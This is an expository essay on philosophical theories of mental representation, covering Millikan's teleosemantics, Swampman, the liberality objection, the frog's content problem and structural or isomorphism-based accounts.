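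Deception can also persist between animals that share some interests. In a game that Shea and colleagues discuss, male animals are of high or low quality, and displaying is a greater burden for low-quality males. A male gains 1 unit by mating. A female gets 2 units from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from refusing.

In one stable outcome, some males display honestly and others deceptively. All the high-quality males display, along with enough low-quality males to make up half of those displaying. Females accept half of the males that display. A low-quality male who displays loses half a unit and has an even chance of gaining 1, so he breaks even. A female who accepts gets 1 unit on average, the same as she would get by refusing. Neither can do better by changing alone. The display means *high quality*, because only matings with high-quality males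 leave both sides better off. When a low-quality male displays and a female accepts him, he has deceived her.

### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The bolt destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends, and appears to write philosophy.

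Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so by Millikan's definition his heart has no proper function, though it pumps, and nothing in his brain is about anything. Davidson himself held that Swampman would have no thoughts, because he had never learned what any word meant. This seems absurd to many philosophers, who say that if Swampman walks straight to the house, he must know where it is.

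Millikan accepts the consequence. In 1984 she had already written that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, even if it were conscious. She argues that she is describing what representation is in the actual world, much as chemists discovered what water is. An imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical structure would not refute the chemists, and in the same way an imaginary man cannot refute a theory about the kind of state that real animals have.

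That defence is sound if history is to representation what chemical structure is to water, but her critics doubt that it is. A neuroscientist could explain Swampman's walk in the same way as Davidson's, by finding a pattern in his brain that corresponds to the streets and steers his legs. So the critics have a point that we can explain how Swampman gets home without appealing to history. Millikan also has a point, because history explains why a brain would contain such a pattern. Davidson's brain has it because he learned the way, using mechanisms for learning that had helped his ancestors, whereas Swampman's has it only by luck.

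Learning can supply functions, as evolution does. Millikan allows that learning can shape a producer and consumer to fit each other. Shea and colleagues treat evolution, learning and choice as processes of the same kind, because in all of them the results of behaviour change the rules that produce later behaviour. Shea's 2018 book also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. The players with the urns have no evolutionary history and begin with no useful rules, but they acquire a signalling system by keeping whatever earns a reward.

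On this view, Swampman can acquire representations quite quickly. If he tries two routes to the shops and his brain keeps the one that gets him there, the retained pattern has a function that it acquired after the lightning struck. Most of what seems absurd about the case is then limited to his first hours. It is unclear how many successes he needs, and there may be no exact number, just as there is no exact generation at which a new trait acquires a function. But his first walk to Davidson's house still comes too early, so anyone who is sure that he knew the way then has to reject Shea's account as well as Millikan's.

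## When something is a consumer and not merely the next effect

On Millikan's theory, Swampman has no representations on his first walk, but many simple processes in ordinary bodies involve them, because a consumer need only have the function of doing something different when the vehicle is present. Clouds still do not represent rain on this theory, because nothing has the function of producing clouds. Nor does the contraction of a biceps represent anything to the bones of the forearm, since the bones have no function of responding to it in one way rather than another. But many causal chains do meet the theory's conditions, and critics say that many of these have nothing to do with representation.

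### A spark and a hormone

Pulling the trigger of a flintlock pistol makes a flint strike steel, which produces a spark that lights the powder. The trigger, flint and steel have the function of making a spark when somebody pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding when a spark touches it. The spark therefore has a producer and a consumer, but hardly anyone would say that it represents to the powder that somebody has pulled the trigger.

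A pistol gets its functions from a gunsmith, so a defender of Millikan might set that example aside. The philosopher Peter Schulte gives a biological one. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Suppose, for simplicity, that only concentrated blood makes the hypothalamus release the hormone, and that only the hormone makes the kidneys save water. The hormone then meets Millikan's conditions, so on her account it should represent that the blood is too concentrated.

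Saying that the hormone represents the blood's concentration would not improve a physiologist's explanations. She can already explain how the kidneys keep the blood at a healthy concentration: concentrated blood causes the release of the hormone, which causes the kidneys to save water, and both steps are functions of the organs involved. If a patient's blood stays too concentrated, she can check whether the hypothalamus releases too little hormone or the kidneys fail to respond. She can also explain why animals have the mechanism, since it kept their ancestors alive. Talk of representation would let her call some faults misrepresentations, but it would not help her understand them.

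This is the *liberality objection*. Its best-known proponent is Tyler Burge, who holds that a theory should attribute representations only where doing so explains something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that theories like Millikan's attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing, and that every other attempt to define representation in more basic terms has the same fault.

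Some philosophers accept the liberal result. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, defends it for states such as the one in a male stickleback's brain that makes him attack anything with a red belly. A single cue triggers this state, which triggers a single response. Artiga sees no reason to deny that such states are representations, since scientists often call them that and a good philosophical theory also counts them as such. He thinks the critics rely on an argument from exclusion, which concludes that there is no representation because a scientist could explain the fish's attack without mentioning one.

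Put that way, the argument would prove too much, because a physicist could in principle describe any system, including a person reading a map, without mentioning representation. The objection needs the stronger claim that talk of representation would add nothing to the non-representational explanation. In *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), a reply to Artiga, Schulte distinguishes the exclusion argument from what he considers the real explanatory challenge, and maintains that Artiga has not met it. The stronger claim looks right for vasopressin but is less clearly right for the stickleback.

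### Pumps, sponges and compasses

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) turns the objection into a demand that he calls the *job description challenge*. Anyone who explains behaviour by internal representations must say what a state does in a physical system that makes it serve as a representation, and not only as a relay that passes an effect along.

If a biologist calls a structure in a cell a pump, but explains how it pumps only by saying that it soaks up a certain chemical, she has described a sponge. The structure may still matter a great deal to the cell, and her theory may be correct about everything except the word "pump". Ramsey thinks many theories in neuroscience have the same problem, because they describe states that certain stimuli reliably set off and call those states representations without describing any work that only a representation does.

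An account of content doesn't automatically explain why something serves as a representation. A compass needle carries information about north because its position depends on where north is. Somebody could understand that dependence without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. The needle serves as a representation because people use it this way, but a theory of the mind cannot assume a person as the user.

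So an account of representation can fail by leaving the user's understanding unexplained, or by explaining it with something so common that it has no connection with representing. Ramsey accuses Millikan of the first failure, because he finds it unclear what "consuming" a representation amounts to inside a brain, and he accuses Dretske of the second. An example of the second is what Ramsey calls the "receptor notion", which Akagi describes in *Representation Re-construed*. On this notion, a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges would represent edges, but the firing pin of a gun would also represent the state of the trigger. Akagi agrees that this is absurd but doubts that cognitive scientists use so loose a notion.

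Ramsey admits that his challenge calls for a judgement about what is recognisably a representation, so it is hard to settle disputed cases with the challenge alone. Reflexes are the main disputed case. For example, the pupil narrows in bright light. If light intensity is the only trigger, the signal from the light-sensitive cells looks like a relay.

Dretske's test was whether behaviour changes when the information changes. A bird that has learned from wasp stings to avoid striped insects will usually lose the habit if all the striped insects around it become harmless. But predators that avoid brightly coloured poisonous frogs from birth would go on avoiding bright frogs even in a place where the only ones are harmless mimics. Dretske concluded that what these predators' visual states indicate makes no difference to what they do.

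Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, replies that the information a state carries makes a difference to whether the behaviour succeeds. If 90 of every 100 bright frogs are poisonous, 90 of every 100 avoidances save the predator from harm. If harmless mimics spread until only 10 of every 100 are poisonous, 90 of every 100 avoidances make the predator miss a meal. The visual state still has the same causes and effects inside the animal, so the difference in success can be explained by the information the state carries but not by its causal role as a relay.

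Ganson is right that we need to explain success as well as movement. But the same argument applies to vasopressin. A doctor can give a patient synthetic vasopressin, and the kidneys will save water as usual, but this does no good if the patient's blood is already dilute. The success of the kidneys' response therefore depends on the state of the blood, just as the success of avoidance depends on the frogs. This kind of dependence seems necessary for representation, but it doesn't distinguish a consumer from the next organ in a chain.

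### Many stimuli, one condition

One way to exclude the hormone is to look at how the vehicle arises. A plover nesting on a beach performs a distracting display when it sees a predator near its eggs. A fox's image on the bird's retina is only a quarter as tall at forty metres as at ten, and the image changes again when the fox turns or a cloud passes over. The visual system still produces the same state because it contains what psychologists call *constancy mechanisms*, which let it detect one distant condition from many different patterns of stimulation.

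Burge regards constancy as the distinguishing feature of perceptual representation. Schulte, building on earlier work by Kim Sterelny, has turned this into a requirement that a theory of Millikan's type could adopt. Under this requirement, a sensory state is a representation only if its producer has the function of making it when some distant condition holds, and makes it in response to a range of stimuli that each indicate that condition. Vasopressin does not meet the requirement, since by assumption only one stimulus causes its release.

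The condition also clarifies what the word "representation" adds. A biologist could explain one display by describing the exact pattern of light that reached the plover's eye. That explanation would be true but narrow, because the bird would also have displayed if the fox had stood a little to the left and a different pattern had reached its eye. Saying that the bird represented a predator covers all these cases. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a *robust-process explanation*.

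How varied the stimuli have to be is a separate question. Shea has a related requirement, that outcomes be robust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely does. It would be surprising if adding a second trigger were enough to give a plant representations.

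The philosopher Patrick Butlin raises a different objection, that some representations come from a single kind of stimulus. Honeybees that smell a familiar flower's scent in the hive will fly to places where they have found that flower before. Suppose a bee's internal state for chrysanthemum scent arises only when a certain mixture of chemicals reaches its antennae, with no constancy mechanism involved. The scent state still doesn't send the bee anywhere by itself. Where the bee goes depends on its stored record of where the chrysanthemums are, it can make the same flight for other reasons, and rewards can change whether it responds at all.

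Here talk of representation does add something. The scent in the hive is not enough to explain why the bee flew to one particular bed of flowers, so the explanation has to mention the stored location too. (Burge thinks that states of smell are usually not representations, so he might accept that this one isn't.) The bee example makes it hard to believe that representation requires constancy. It doesn't rule out that constancy is *enough* for representation, and Butlin leaves that open.

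### The active consumer

According to Butlin, the difference is that the bee has an *active consumer*. The bee can fly anyway, and the scent helps it fly to a place when conditions make going there worthwhile. We can therefore explain how the bee manages to fly separately from how it comes to fly to the right place at the right time. For the kidneys there is only one explanation, because the release of the hormone is how they come to save more water.

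A tree and an ant make the contrast clearer. Silk trees fold their leaves at night and open them by day. Chemicals whose levels follow the tree's internal clock act on channels in the cells of a joint at the base of the leaf, so water flows in or out of the cells and the joint changes shape. The joint seems as passive as the kidneys. When some ants detect an alarm chemical from another ant, they rush towards its source. This response is quite stereotyped, but an ant can turn and run on many other occasions, and it seems natural to say that the ant responds to the chemical and not merely that the chemical moves it.

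Butlin tries three ways of stating the difference without relying on intuitions about the cases. One is that a consumer must be able to respond to the same vehicle in more than one way, as part of its function. But if silk trees could also make a substance that blocked the channels and kept the leaves open when the level of the leaf-closing chemical was high, the joint would have two responses to that chemical without being any more active than before.

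We could require that a consumer be able to produce the same behaviour without the vehicle. This fits the ant, which doesn't need an alarm to run, but vasopressin could also pass this test without any change in how it works. It would pass if another organ could also detect concentrated blood and release a second hormone with the same effect on the kidneys.

His preferred version compares two mechanisms inside the consumer. One is the narrowest mechanism whose function involves responding differently to the vehicle, and the other is the narrowest mechanism that generates the resulting behaviour. The vehicle is a representation only if, for at least one behaviour it causes, neither mechanism is part of the other, though they may share parts. In the silk tree, the channels respond to the chemical and the whole joint moves the leaf. The channels are part of the joint, so the chemical is not a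 representation by this standard. In the ant, one mechanism detects the alarm and sets off another that moves the legs, and neither contains the other.

An actual flintlock is a problem for this version. The spark lights a pinch of priming powder in a pan outside the barrel, and the flash passes through a small hole to the main charge. The pan responds to the spark, and the loaded barrel fires the shot. Neither is part of the other, so the spark seems to count as a representation after all, merely because the pistol has one more stage than the simple description included. One could also require that something other than the pan be able to set off the charge, as many things can set an ant running, but a pistol with two pans could presumably be built to meet that requirement.

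Butlin worries about how the condition applies to brains. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, appears to represent how rewarding different outcomes would be. Other mechanisms combine this signal with information about which actions lead to which outcomes to calculate each action's value. If the behaviour in question is this calculation, it is doubtful that separate mechanisms respond to the reward signal and generate the result. If it is the whole person's action, the mechanisms are separate, because one system selects the action and another carries it out. So whether the reward signal meets the condition depends on which behaviour one counts as its effect. Butlin thinks the condition's success in other cases is some reason to count the whole person's action.

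### Does the consumer have to understand?

Requiring more of the consumer revives an old problem. In a 1978 passage that Ramsey quotes, Dennett argues that something is a representation only for or to someone, and that this someone must have understanding, beliefs and goals. If that someone is inside the head, it is a *homunculus*, a little person who reads the brain's representations, and its own beliefs would need another little person to read them. Dennett concludes that psychology seems impossible, because it can work neither with homunculi nor without them.

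His solution is to break the homunculus into parts that are each less clever than the whole. Suppose a mechanism in the hiker's brain turns her stored route into steps. One part compares the stored pattern for the next landmark with the input from her eyes, and responds strongly when they match. Another tracks her place on the route, advancing by one at each match. A third sends the turn stored at that place to the mechanisms that move her legs. None of these parts needs to know what a church is. The comparing part might consist of cells that do nothing except fire when two inputs arrive together, and nobody would suppose that such a cell understands anything.

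This stops the regress, provided that the parts do get simpler. If an active consumer needed active parts at every level, there could be no active consumers, because the cells at the lowest level are as passive as the kidneys. The hiker's route-following mechanism must therefore be active because of how its parts are organised, which allows other states to affect what a stored turn leads to.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, reaches a similar position in answer to Ramsey. He leaves open whether a simple detector represents anything. In his view, it becomes a *mental* representation when it belongs to a system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behaviour, helps to guide behaviour concerning the things it detects, and has this role because of distinctively cognitive kinds of processing. One of his examples of such processing is the training method that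 adjusts a network's connections according to its errors. A firing pin is not part of such a system. The proposal is helpful for brains, but less so when the dispute is about which processes are cognitive, because it relies on an independent answer to that question.

### Four tests

None of these conditions classifies every case, so it seems better to ask several questions about a suspected consumer than to look for a single definition.

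1. Sensitivity to the vehicle: if the vehicle changes and nothing else does, does the system respond differently? If not, the system is not using it, however easily a scientist can read it.
2. Alternative responses: can the system do something else when the vehicle is present, and can it produce the same behaviour when the vehicle is absent?
3. Combination with other states: does what the vehicle leads to depend on other things the system has stored, perceived or set as a goal?
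4. Success that depends on the target: if the vehicle and the response stay the same but the target changes, does the response stop being useful?

Applied to the simplified cases, the tests give these results:

| | Sensitivity | Alternatives | Combination | Success depends on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys and vasopressin | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pupil and light signal | Yes | No | No | Yes |
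| Ant and alarm chemical | Yes | It can run without the alarm | Little, if the response is fixed | Yes |
| Bee and scent state | Yes | Yes | Yes, with stored locations | Yes |

Failing the first or the last test should disqualify a candidate. A liberal such as Artiga or Ganson can require only these two tests and count the pupil's signal as a representation. A system can pass the second and third tests to different degrees. The better it does on them, the less a description of the vehicle's causes and effects can replace an explanation that mentions what the vehicle is about.

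## How a vehicle comes to be about one thing rather than another

Even if a vehicle has a consumer that passes all four tests, we may still not know what the vehicle is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it one content rather than another. Philosophers have discussed the second question at length using the example of a frog.

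The frog's tongue darts out when something small, dark and moving crosses its field of view. In between, its visual system produces a certain state in its brain, and its prey-catching mechanism responds to that state. Usually the small dark thing is a fly, and the frog eats it. If somebody flicks a pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. Whether its brain state was mistaken about the pellet depends on the state's content, for which there are three main candidates:

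| Content of the state | A fly | A pellet | A small, dark, edible beetle | An experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Something small, dark and moving* | Correct | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| *Frog food* | Correct | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |
| *A fly* | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

(The example of the hand is based on a real case. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch all sorts of unsuitable things, including their own limbs.) Watching the frog doesn't tell us which row is right, because it snaps in every column.

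### What sets the state off

On the simplest causal theory, a state has the content *there is an F here* if and only if every state of that type is caused by an F. Suppose that Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. A fox has now caused a state of this type, so cats are not its only causes. On this theory, the state means at most *a cat or a small fox*, in which case Joan was right. The same reasoning applies to any apparent mistake, so no state could ever be mistaken. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, Jerry Fodor's term, which refers to the "or" in the resulting content.

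Counting only the causes that operate in good conditions may fix the problem for Joan, who would probably have recognised the fox in better light. It doesn't help with the frog, which snaps at pellets even in perfect light.

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causes depend on which. Foxes make Joan think of cats only because cats do. If cats stopped having that effect on her, foxes would stop too, but cats would still have it if foxes stopped. For the frog, this test seems to favour *something small, dark and moving*. Flies set off the frog's state by looking that way, so if things with that look stopped setting it off, flies would stop too. But if flies became large and pale, pellets would still set it off.

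Dretske's strict notion of indication left no room for error, so he later brought in functions, which a thing can fail to perform. On this view, a representation's content is what it has the function of indicating. But he saw that it can be unclear which function a thing has, and he illustrated this with ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north and so downwards, into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, since they did that correctly.

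The frog's visual state raises the same difficulty. It indicates a fly through a pattern of light on the retina, so if evolution favoured frogs whose states indicated flies, it also favoured frogs whose states indicated the pattern. A theory of content therefore has to solve the *problem of distal content*, which is to explain why perception is about things at a distance rather than light or nerve signals. For example, someone who sees a chair across the room can walk over and sit on it, so her perception guides her actions towards the chair rather than the pattern of light.

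Dretske answered that a creature's representations have definite contents only if it can learn new signs of the same distant condition. If a creature could learn to detect flies by their buzz, smell and any number of other signs, no fixed list of nearby causes would cover all the ways it could detect them, and the fly would be the only thing those ways had in common. Philosophers disagree about whether this works. The requirement also seems to deny definite contents to any innate perceptual system, which is a serious drawback, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

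On Karen Neander's theory of this kind, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system was selected to respond to by producing that state. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. It is not sensitive to nutritional value, since it responds to a pellet with no food value just as it does to a fly, and evolution cannot have selected frogs for a sensitivity they never had. The state it produces therefore represents *something small, dark and moving*. The system also responds to light on the retina, but Neander argues that the state does not represent the light, because evolution favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse.

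One advantage of Neander's theory is that it fits the science of vision. Mainstream theories of vision hold that a visual system first represents an object's surface features, and only afterwards the deeper properties that matter to survival. To explain how a frog picks out its prey, a scientist needs to know about size, darkness and movement.

But on this theory a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Neander can still say that a frog that goes for a hand is in error, so the theory allows for some mistakes. The more persistent difficulty is that many representations are not caused by what they represent. A thought about tomorrow, for example, is not caused by tomorrow. This example is less damaging because Neander offers her theory only for sensory states, but then something else has to explain thoughts about tomorrow. The theory may also have trouble with perception. Ganson objects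 that people judge distance partly from cues that are statistically but not causally linked to it.

### What the response needs

Millikan starts with the consumer, here the frog's prey-catching mechanism, whose function is to feed the frog. In the past it succeeded because there was food where the tongue went, so the content of the state is *frog food here now*.

This rules out the light on the retina, because frogs do not feed on light. It also explains how a state can be about something that its owner cannot detect directly. Millikan asks how else a tortoise could represent that there is food in a certain direction, since it cannot see that something is nutritious.

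The main difficulty is deciding which of a mechanism's effects determines the content. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spread because it took up more oxygen. This let the antelopes live on higher ground, where they found better pasture and so stayed healthier and left more descendants. Each effect helped to explain why the haemoglobin spread, so each has some claim to be its function. Similarly, the frog's mechanism catches small dark things, which feeds the frog and so helps it to reproduce. The content should mention small dark things if the mechanism's function is to catch them, but food if its function is to feed the frog.

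Papineau proposes using only a part's *specific function*. If we break a system down until we reach a component that we don't break down further, that component's specific function is its most immediate effect. For the frog's tongue mechanism, this is presumably getting food into the frog, not producing offspring. Critics doubt that this always gives a single answer, and one could still ask why the immediate effect is getting *food* into the frog rather than small dark things.

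Content can also become too specific. An infected fly might kill the frog, and so might a crow standing beside a healthy fly. Past successes therefore depended on the absence of infection and crows, so the state seems to mean *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, and so on. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing a state with that content only if something reaching the frog's eyes carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. The reply is plausible, but it relies on what the producer can detect, which brings her closer to Neander than her original theory did, since nothing reaching the frog's eyes distinguishes nutritious things from pellets that look the same either. She would presumably say that the look of a fly carries information about food because flies are usually food, even if pellets occasionally look like them.

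Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to show that a theory like Millikan's can assign a content that seems to have nothing to do with the creature's mind. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Animals called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because it kept the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there are no snorf about, and the kimu don't represent red. Pietroski says that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

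Millikan accepts that the state is about snorf. The flag doesn't refute her view, because she can say that it fools the kimu as a pellet fools a frog. But her view has the awkward consequence that the kimu represent snorf even though they may never have seen one and might not recognise one in front of them. Carolyn Price defends Millikan on the ground that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. This defence seems weak, since people climb hills just to see the sunrise.

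The science of vision suggests a partial compromise. One part of a visual system can be the consumer of another, as in Papineau's example of edges and objects. If the frog's brain has an early state that later processing uses to pick out things by how they look, and a later state that controls the tongue, the early state could represent something small, dark and moving, and the later one food. If one state does both jobs, the disagreement remains.

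### What the vehicle is like

Structural theories start from the vehicle. They require it to share a pattern of relations with what it represents, in the way that taller columns of mercury go with higher temperatures. A map need not share a town's colour or size. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie call this *second-order resemblance*, and Cummins uses the mathematical term *isomorphism*, a one-to-one pairing of two sets of things that preserves the relations among them. In her review of his book, Millikan explains that for Cummins a vehicle equally represents everything to which it is isomorphic.

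Such theories are attractive because they explain why representations are useful. *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) gives the example of a map of Oxford. Someone who wants the shortest way across the city can trace several routes on the map, measure them, and take the shortest. This works because the shortest route on the map corresponds to the shortest route on the ground. The map would be no use without that correspondence, whatever caused it to have its lines and whatever anyone had done with it before.

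Structure only partly explains what a state of the frog's brain represents. Suppose that neighbouring cells in its brain respond to things in neighbouring places. The pattern of cells then matches the layout of places, which can explain how a particular state represents *where* something is, but doesn't distinguish a fly from a pellet in the same place. Cummins treats simple detectors much as he treats a car's warning lights, with the target rather than the content contributing nearly everything. But this moves the question to the target, because we still have to ask whether the frog's mechanism is for detecting flies, food or small dark things.

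Likeness also runs both ways, so a town resembles its map as much as the map resembles the town, but nobody would say that the town represents the map. O'Brien answers this by adding a consumer, such as a hiker who uses the map to get around the town and not the reverse. O'Brien also uses the consumer to narrow down what the vehicle could be about. The curvatures of a thermostat's metal strip match any series of quantities with the same order, but the strip controls a furnace that heats a particular room, so it is about the temperature in that room. He says the match of order then determines which temperature each curvature represents.

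### A gauge with three heights

A simple gauge has a pointer that can stand at three heights, and its tank can be empty, half full or full. Each height can be paired with a different level in six ways, since the first height can go with any of the three levels, the second with either of the remaining two, and the third with the one left (3 × 2 × 1 = 6).

| Low | Middle | High | Does the middle height go with the middle level? |
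|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Half full | Full | Yes |
| Full | Half full | Empty | Yes |
| Empty | Full | Half full | No |
| Half full | Empty | Full | No |
| Half full | Full | Empty | No |
| Full | Empty | Half full | No |

The middle height lies between the other two, and half full lies between empty and full. If the pairing has to preserve this relation of *between*, only the first two rows remain possible. The requirement rules out more pairings as the number of heights and levels grows. With ten of each, there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, and only two preserve *between*.

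But the two that survive are opposites. On one, a low pointer means that the tank is empty, and on the other, that it is full. The second is also a reasonable way to build a gauge, because some people need to know how much room is left in a tank. Requiring *higher* to go with *fuller* would leave only the first row, but this would add a rule for reading the gauge, because nothing in the gauge or the tank determines that pairing.

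A consumer can supply the rule without understanding it. Suppose a valve lets water into the tank whenever the pointer is low, and people have kept such valves because they stop tanks from running dry. The valve does its job only if a low pointer goes with an empty tank, so for this valve *low* means *empty*. If the owners had instead kept a valve that opens when the pointer is high, and it had stopped the tank from running dry because a high pointer went with an empty tank, *high* would mean *empty*. O'Brien's proposal therefore depends on the consumer more than he acknowledges, because even after the valve has tied the gauge to this tank, likeness allows two opposite readings of the pointer.

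Things get worse if we don't specify in advance which relations have to match. Shea shows that any one-to-one pairing preserves *some* structure. Take the fourth row, where low goes with half full, middle with empty, and high with full. Now consider the operation of moving the pointer up one step, and from the top back to the bottom. To find the matching operation on the tank, start with a level, find the height paired with it, move the pointer one step, and read off the level paired with the new height. In symbols, if *I* is the pairing from heights to levels and *f* is the operation on heights, the operation on levels is

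*g*(*y*) = *I*(*f*(*I*⁻¹(*y*)))

where *I*⁻¹ goes back from levels to heights. Half full leads to low, then to middle, and so to empty. In the same way, empty leads to full, and full leads to half full. It is a bizarre thing for a tank to do, but it is a perfectly good mathematical operation, and the fourth row preserves it exactly.

So the claim that a vehicle is isomorphic to something is almost empty unless we also say which parts and relations count. Specifying them makes the claim hard to satisfy.

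### Cummins against use, Millikan against likeness alone

Cummins wants structure to fix content because he thinks content fixed by use leaves no room for error. In *More about Error* and the chapter after it, he first argues this against theories on which a vehicle's content depends on all the transitions it makes possible inside a system. His chess machine seems to make a mistake when it treats the wrong position as the one it is considering. But if the content of its table is just what the machine does with it, one could equally say that it is playing another game, "schess", in which its choice is correct. Any evidence that the system has misrepresented something would be better evidence that we had assigned the wrong contents.

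Saying that content depends on *ideal* use doesn't help, because the machine may already be an ideal schess player. We would have to know which game it was playing to know which of its moves were lapses.

Millikan picks out correct uses by their past results, as she does with the bees. She calls this *proper* use, and actual use can depart from it. A frog that snaps at a pellet is actually using its state on a pellet, but frogs don't owe their prey-catching mechanisms to pellets. This distinction seems to answer the general charge that use theories make error impossible.

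Cummins has three more specific objections to her view. One is that adaptive use isn't the same as correct use. Light bends as it enters water, so a trout sees an insect above the surface slightly away from where it really is, and the trout's jumping routine compensates. If a trout had the same routine but its visual states gave the insect's true position, it would jump to the wrong place and go hungry. He says correct representation would not be adaptive for that trout.

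The example works only if we can tell which position a state represents without looking at the jumping routine. On Millikan's theory, if a state makes the trout jump to a spot 30 centimetres ahead, and trout have caught insects there, the state means that there is an insect 30 centimetres ahead, whatever the pattern in the brain. The ordinary trout therefore represented the insect's position correctly all along. The redesigned trout has states that match the insect's position by a rule that its jumping routine doesn't follow.

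The other half of the objection is that mistakes can be adaptive, as with the field mouse that runs from crows. A trout may likewise benefit from treating every small black particle as an insect, if enough of them are insects. Millikan and Papineau's answer about false alarms applies here too.

Cummins takes his second, stronger objection from Fodor. If two properties always go together in an animal's surroundings, representing one is as useful as representing the other, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. For example, if all the small dark things near a pond are flies, a frog that represents small dark things does no better or worse than one that represents flies.

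His third objection is that Millikan gets the explanation backwards. A rat's mental map of its surroundings is adaptive because it matches them, not the other way around. If we explain the map's correctness by its success, we can't also explain its success by its correctness.

Millikan replies to the whole approach that structure doesn't determine content without a rule for reading it. A mathematician who asks whether two structures are isomorphic has already been told the objects and relations in each, but a piece of paper or a pattern of nerve cells can be divided into parts in indefinitely many ways, with many relations among the parts. So for any chess position, there is some reading on which a chess table in a computer matches it. She finds it odd that Cummins lets the intended use settle the target but ignores how the user is built to read the vehicle. On his view, an application can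 be correct even when the vehicle is upside down for its user, who breaks down trying to use it.

Cummins thinks that a vehicle can have a content that its user is unable to exploit. His example is Galileo's diagrams, in which the vertical direction stood for time, the horizontal for speed, and area for distance travelled. A body that speeds up evenly from rest to 10 metres per second in 4 seconds gives a triangle with an area of ½ × 4 × 10 = 20, which represents 20 metres travelled. If the body speeds up unevenly, one side of the triangle is curved. *More about Error* says that the area still represents the distance, though the geometry of the day had no way of comparing such areas.

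But Galileo's readers had the rule that area stands for distance, and lacked only a method for applying it to curved figures. The example shows that a user's difficulties don't have to limit a vehicle's content, which counts against tying content too closely to what a consumer can manage at a given time. It doesn't show that the diagram would have had this content without any rule. Cummins often writes of the "representational scheme" that a system uses, and Millikan seems right to say that such a scheme would make content determinate because it already includes a rule of projection.

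### What likeness adds

Millikan has sometimes described her own theory in a way that brings it closer to Cummins's. She has written that isomorphism is the basic relation between a representation and what it represents, and that functions come in only to explain error. Shea thinks this gives her theory the wrong shape. Her account of past successes already picks out a rule for reading the vehicles, and any rule that gives each vehicle its own content *is* an isomorphism. The isomorphism is therefore a result of her theory and contributes nothing to the determination of content. (This protects her from the complaint that isomorphisms are too easy to find, since she doesn't have to rely on their being rare.)

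The rule needn't be tidy. If the valve on the tank had been built to respond to the scrambled pairing in the fourth row, and had kept the tank supplied by doing so, that pairing would give the contents. The advantage of a tidy rule is that it covers new cases. Suppose the pointer stops for the first time halfway between low and middle. The scrambled pairing is just a list that doesn't include this height, but the straight pairing extends naturally to a tank that is a quarter full, just as the bees' rule covers dances that no bee has danced before.

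In some cases, a likeness between the vehicles and the world also helps determine what the vehicles are about. Shea gives two conditions for this. The consumer must be able to detect a natural relation among the vehicles and respond to it, and the matching relation in the world must affect whether the response succeeds. Distance on the map of Oxford meets both conditions. The match need not be exact, since a map is still useful when one church is slightly out of place.

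This answers Cummins's third objection without abandoning Millikan's theory. Cummins is right that the rat's map works because it matches the rat's surroundings. But the map also matches countless other things when read in other ways, and none of those matches explains why the rat finds its food. The way the rat's brain uses the map determines which match is relevant, and that match explains the rat's success, so neither explanation is backwards.

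### Mosquitoes, flies and the best explanation

None of this answers Fodor's point about properties that occur together. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two problems that people tend to confuse when discussing the frog. The first concerns the causal chain from the insect through the light to the brain. Artiga thinks Millikan has solved this problem, because the consumer needs the insect and not the light. The second concerns a single link in the chain. The insect is small, nutritious and a fly, and all of these properties seem to matter to the consumer's success.

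His example is the dragonfly. Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire only when a small target moves in the right direction across its view, and their activity then steers the insect towards the target. Dragonflies catch their prey in 95% of cases. If we suppose for now that they eat only mosquitoes, the properties that explain why the steering mechanism has succeeded include being a mosquito, being small, being able to fly and being nutritious.

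Artiga proposes asking which of these properties best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the thing is small, why it flies and why it is nutritious. Being small doesn't explain why it flies or is nutritious, and being nutritious doesn't explain why it is small or flies. So the content is *mosquito*. By the same reasoning, when a toad snaps at a piece of cardboard, its state means *fly* and so misrepresents the cardboard.

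In an earlier proposal that also looked at what connects the properties, Manolo Martínez identified the content with a natural kind, a cluster of properties that some underlying mechanism keeps together. Artiga objects that this doesn't exclude patterns of light on the eye, and that an animal may represent something like redness, which probably isn't such a kind. Artiga's own proposal allows for redness, because if only one property explains the consumer's success, there are no others to choose between.

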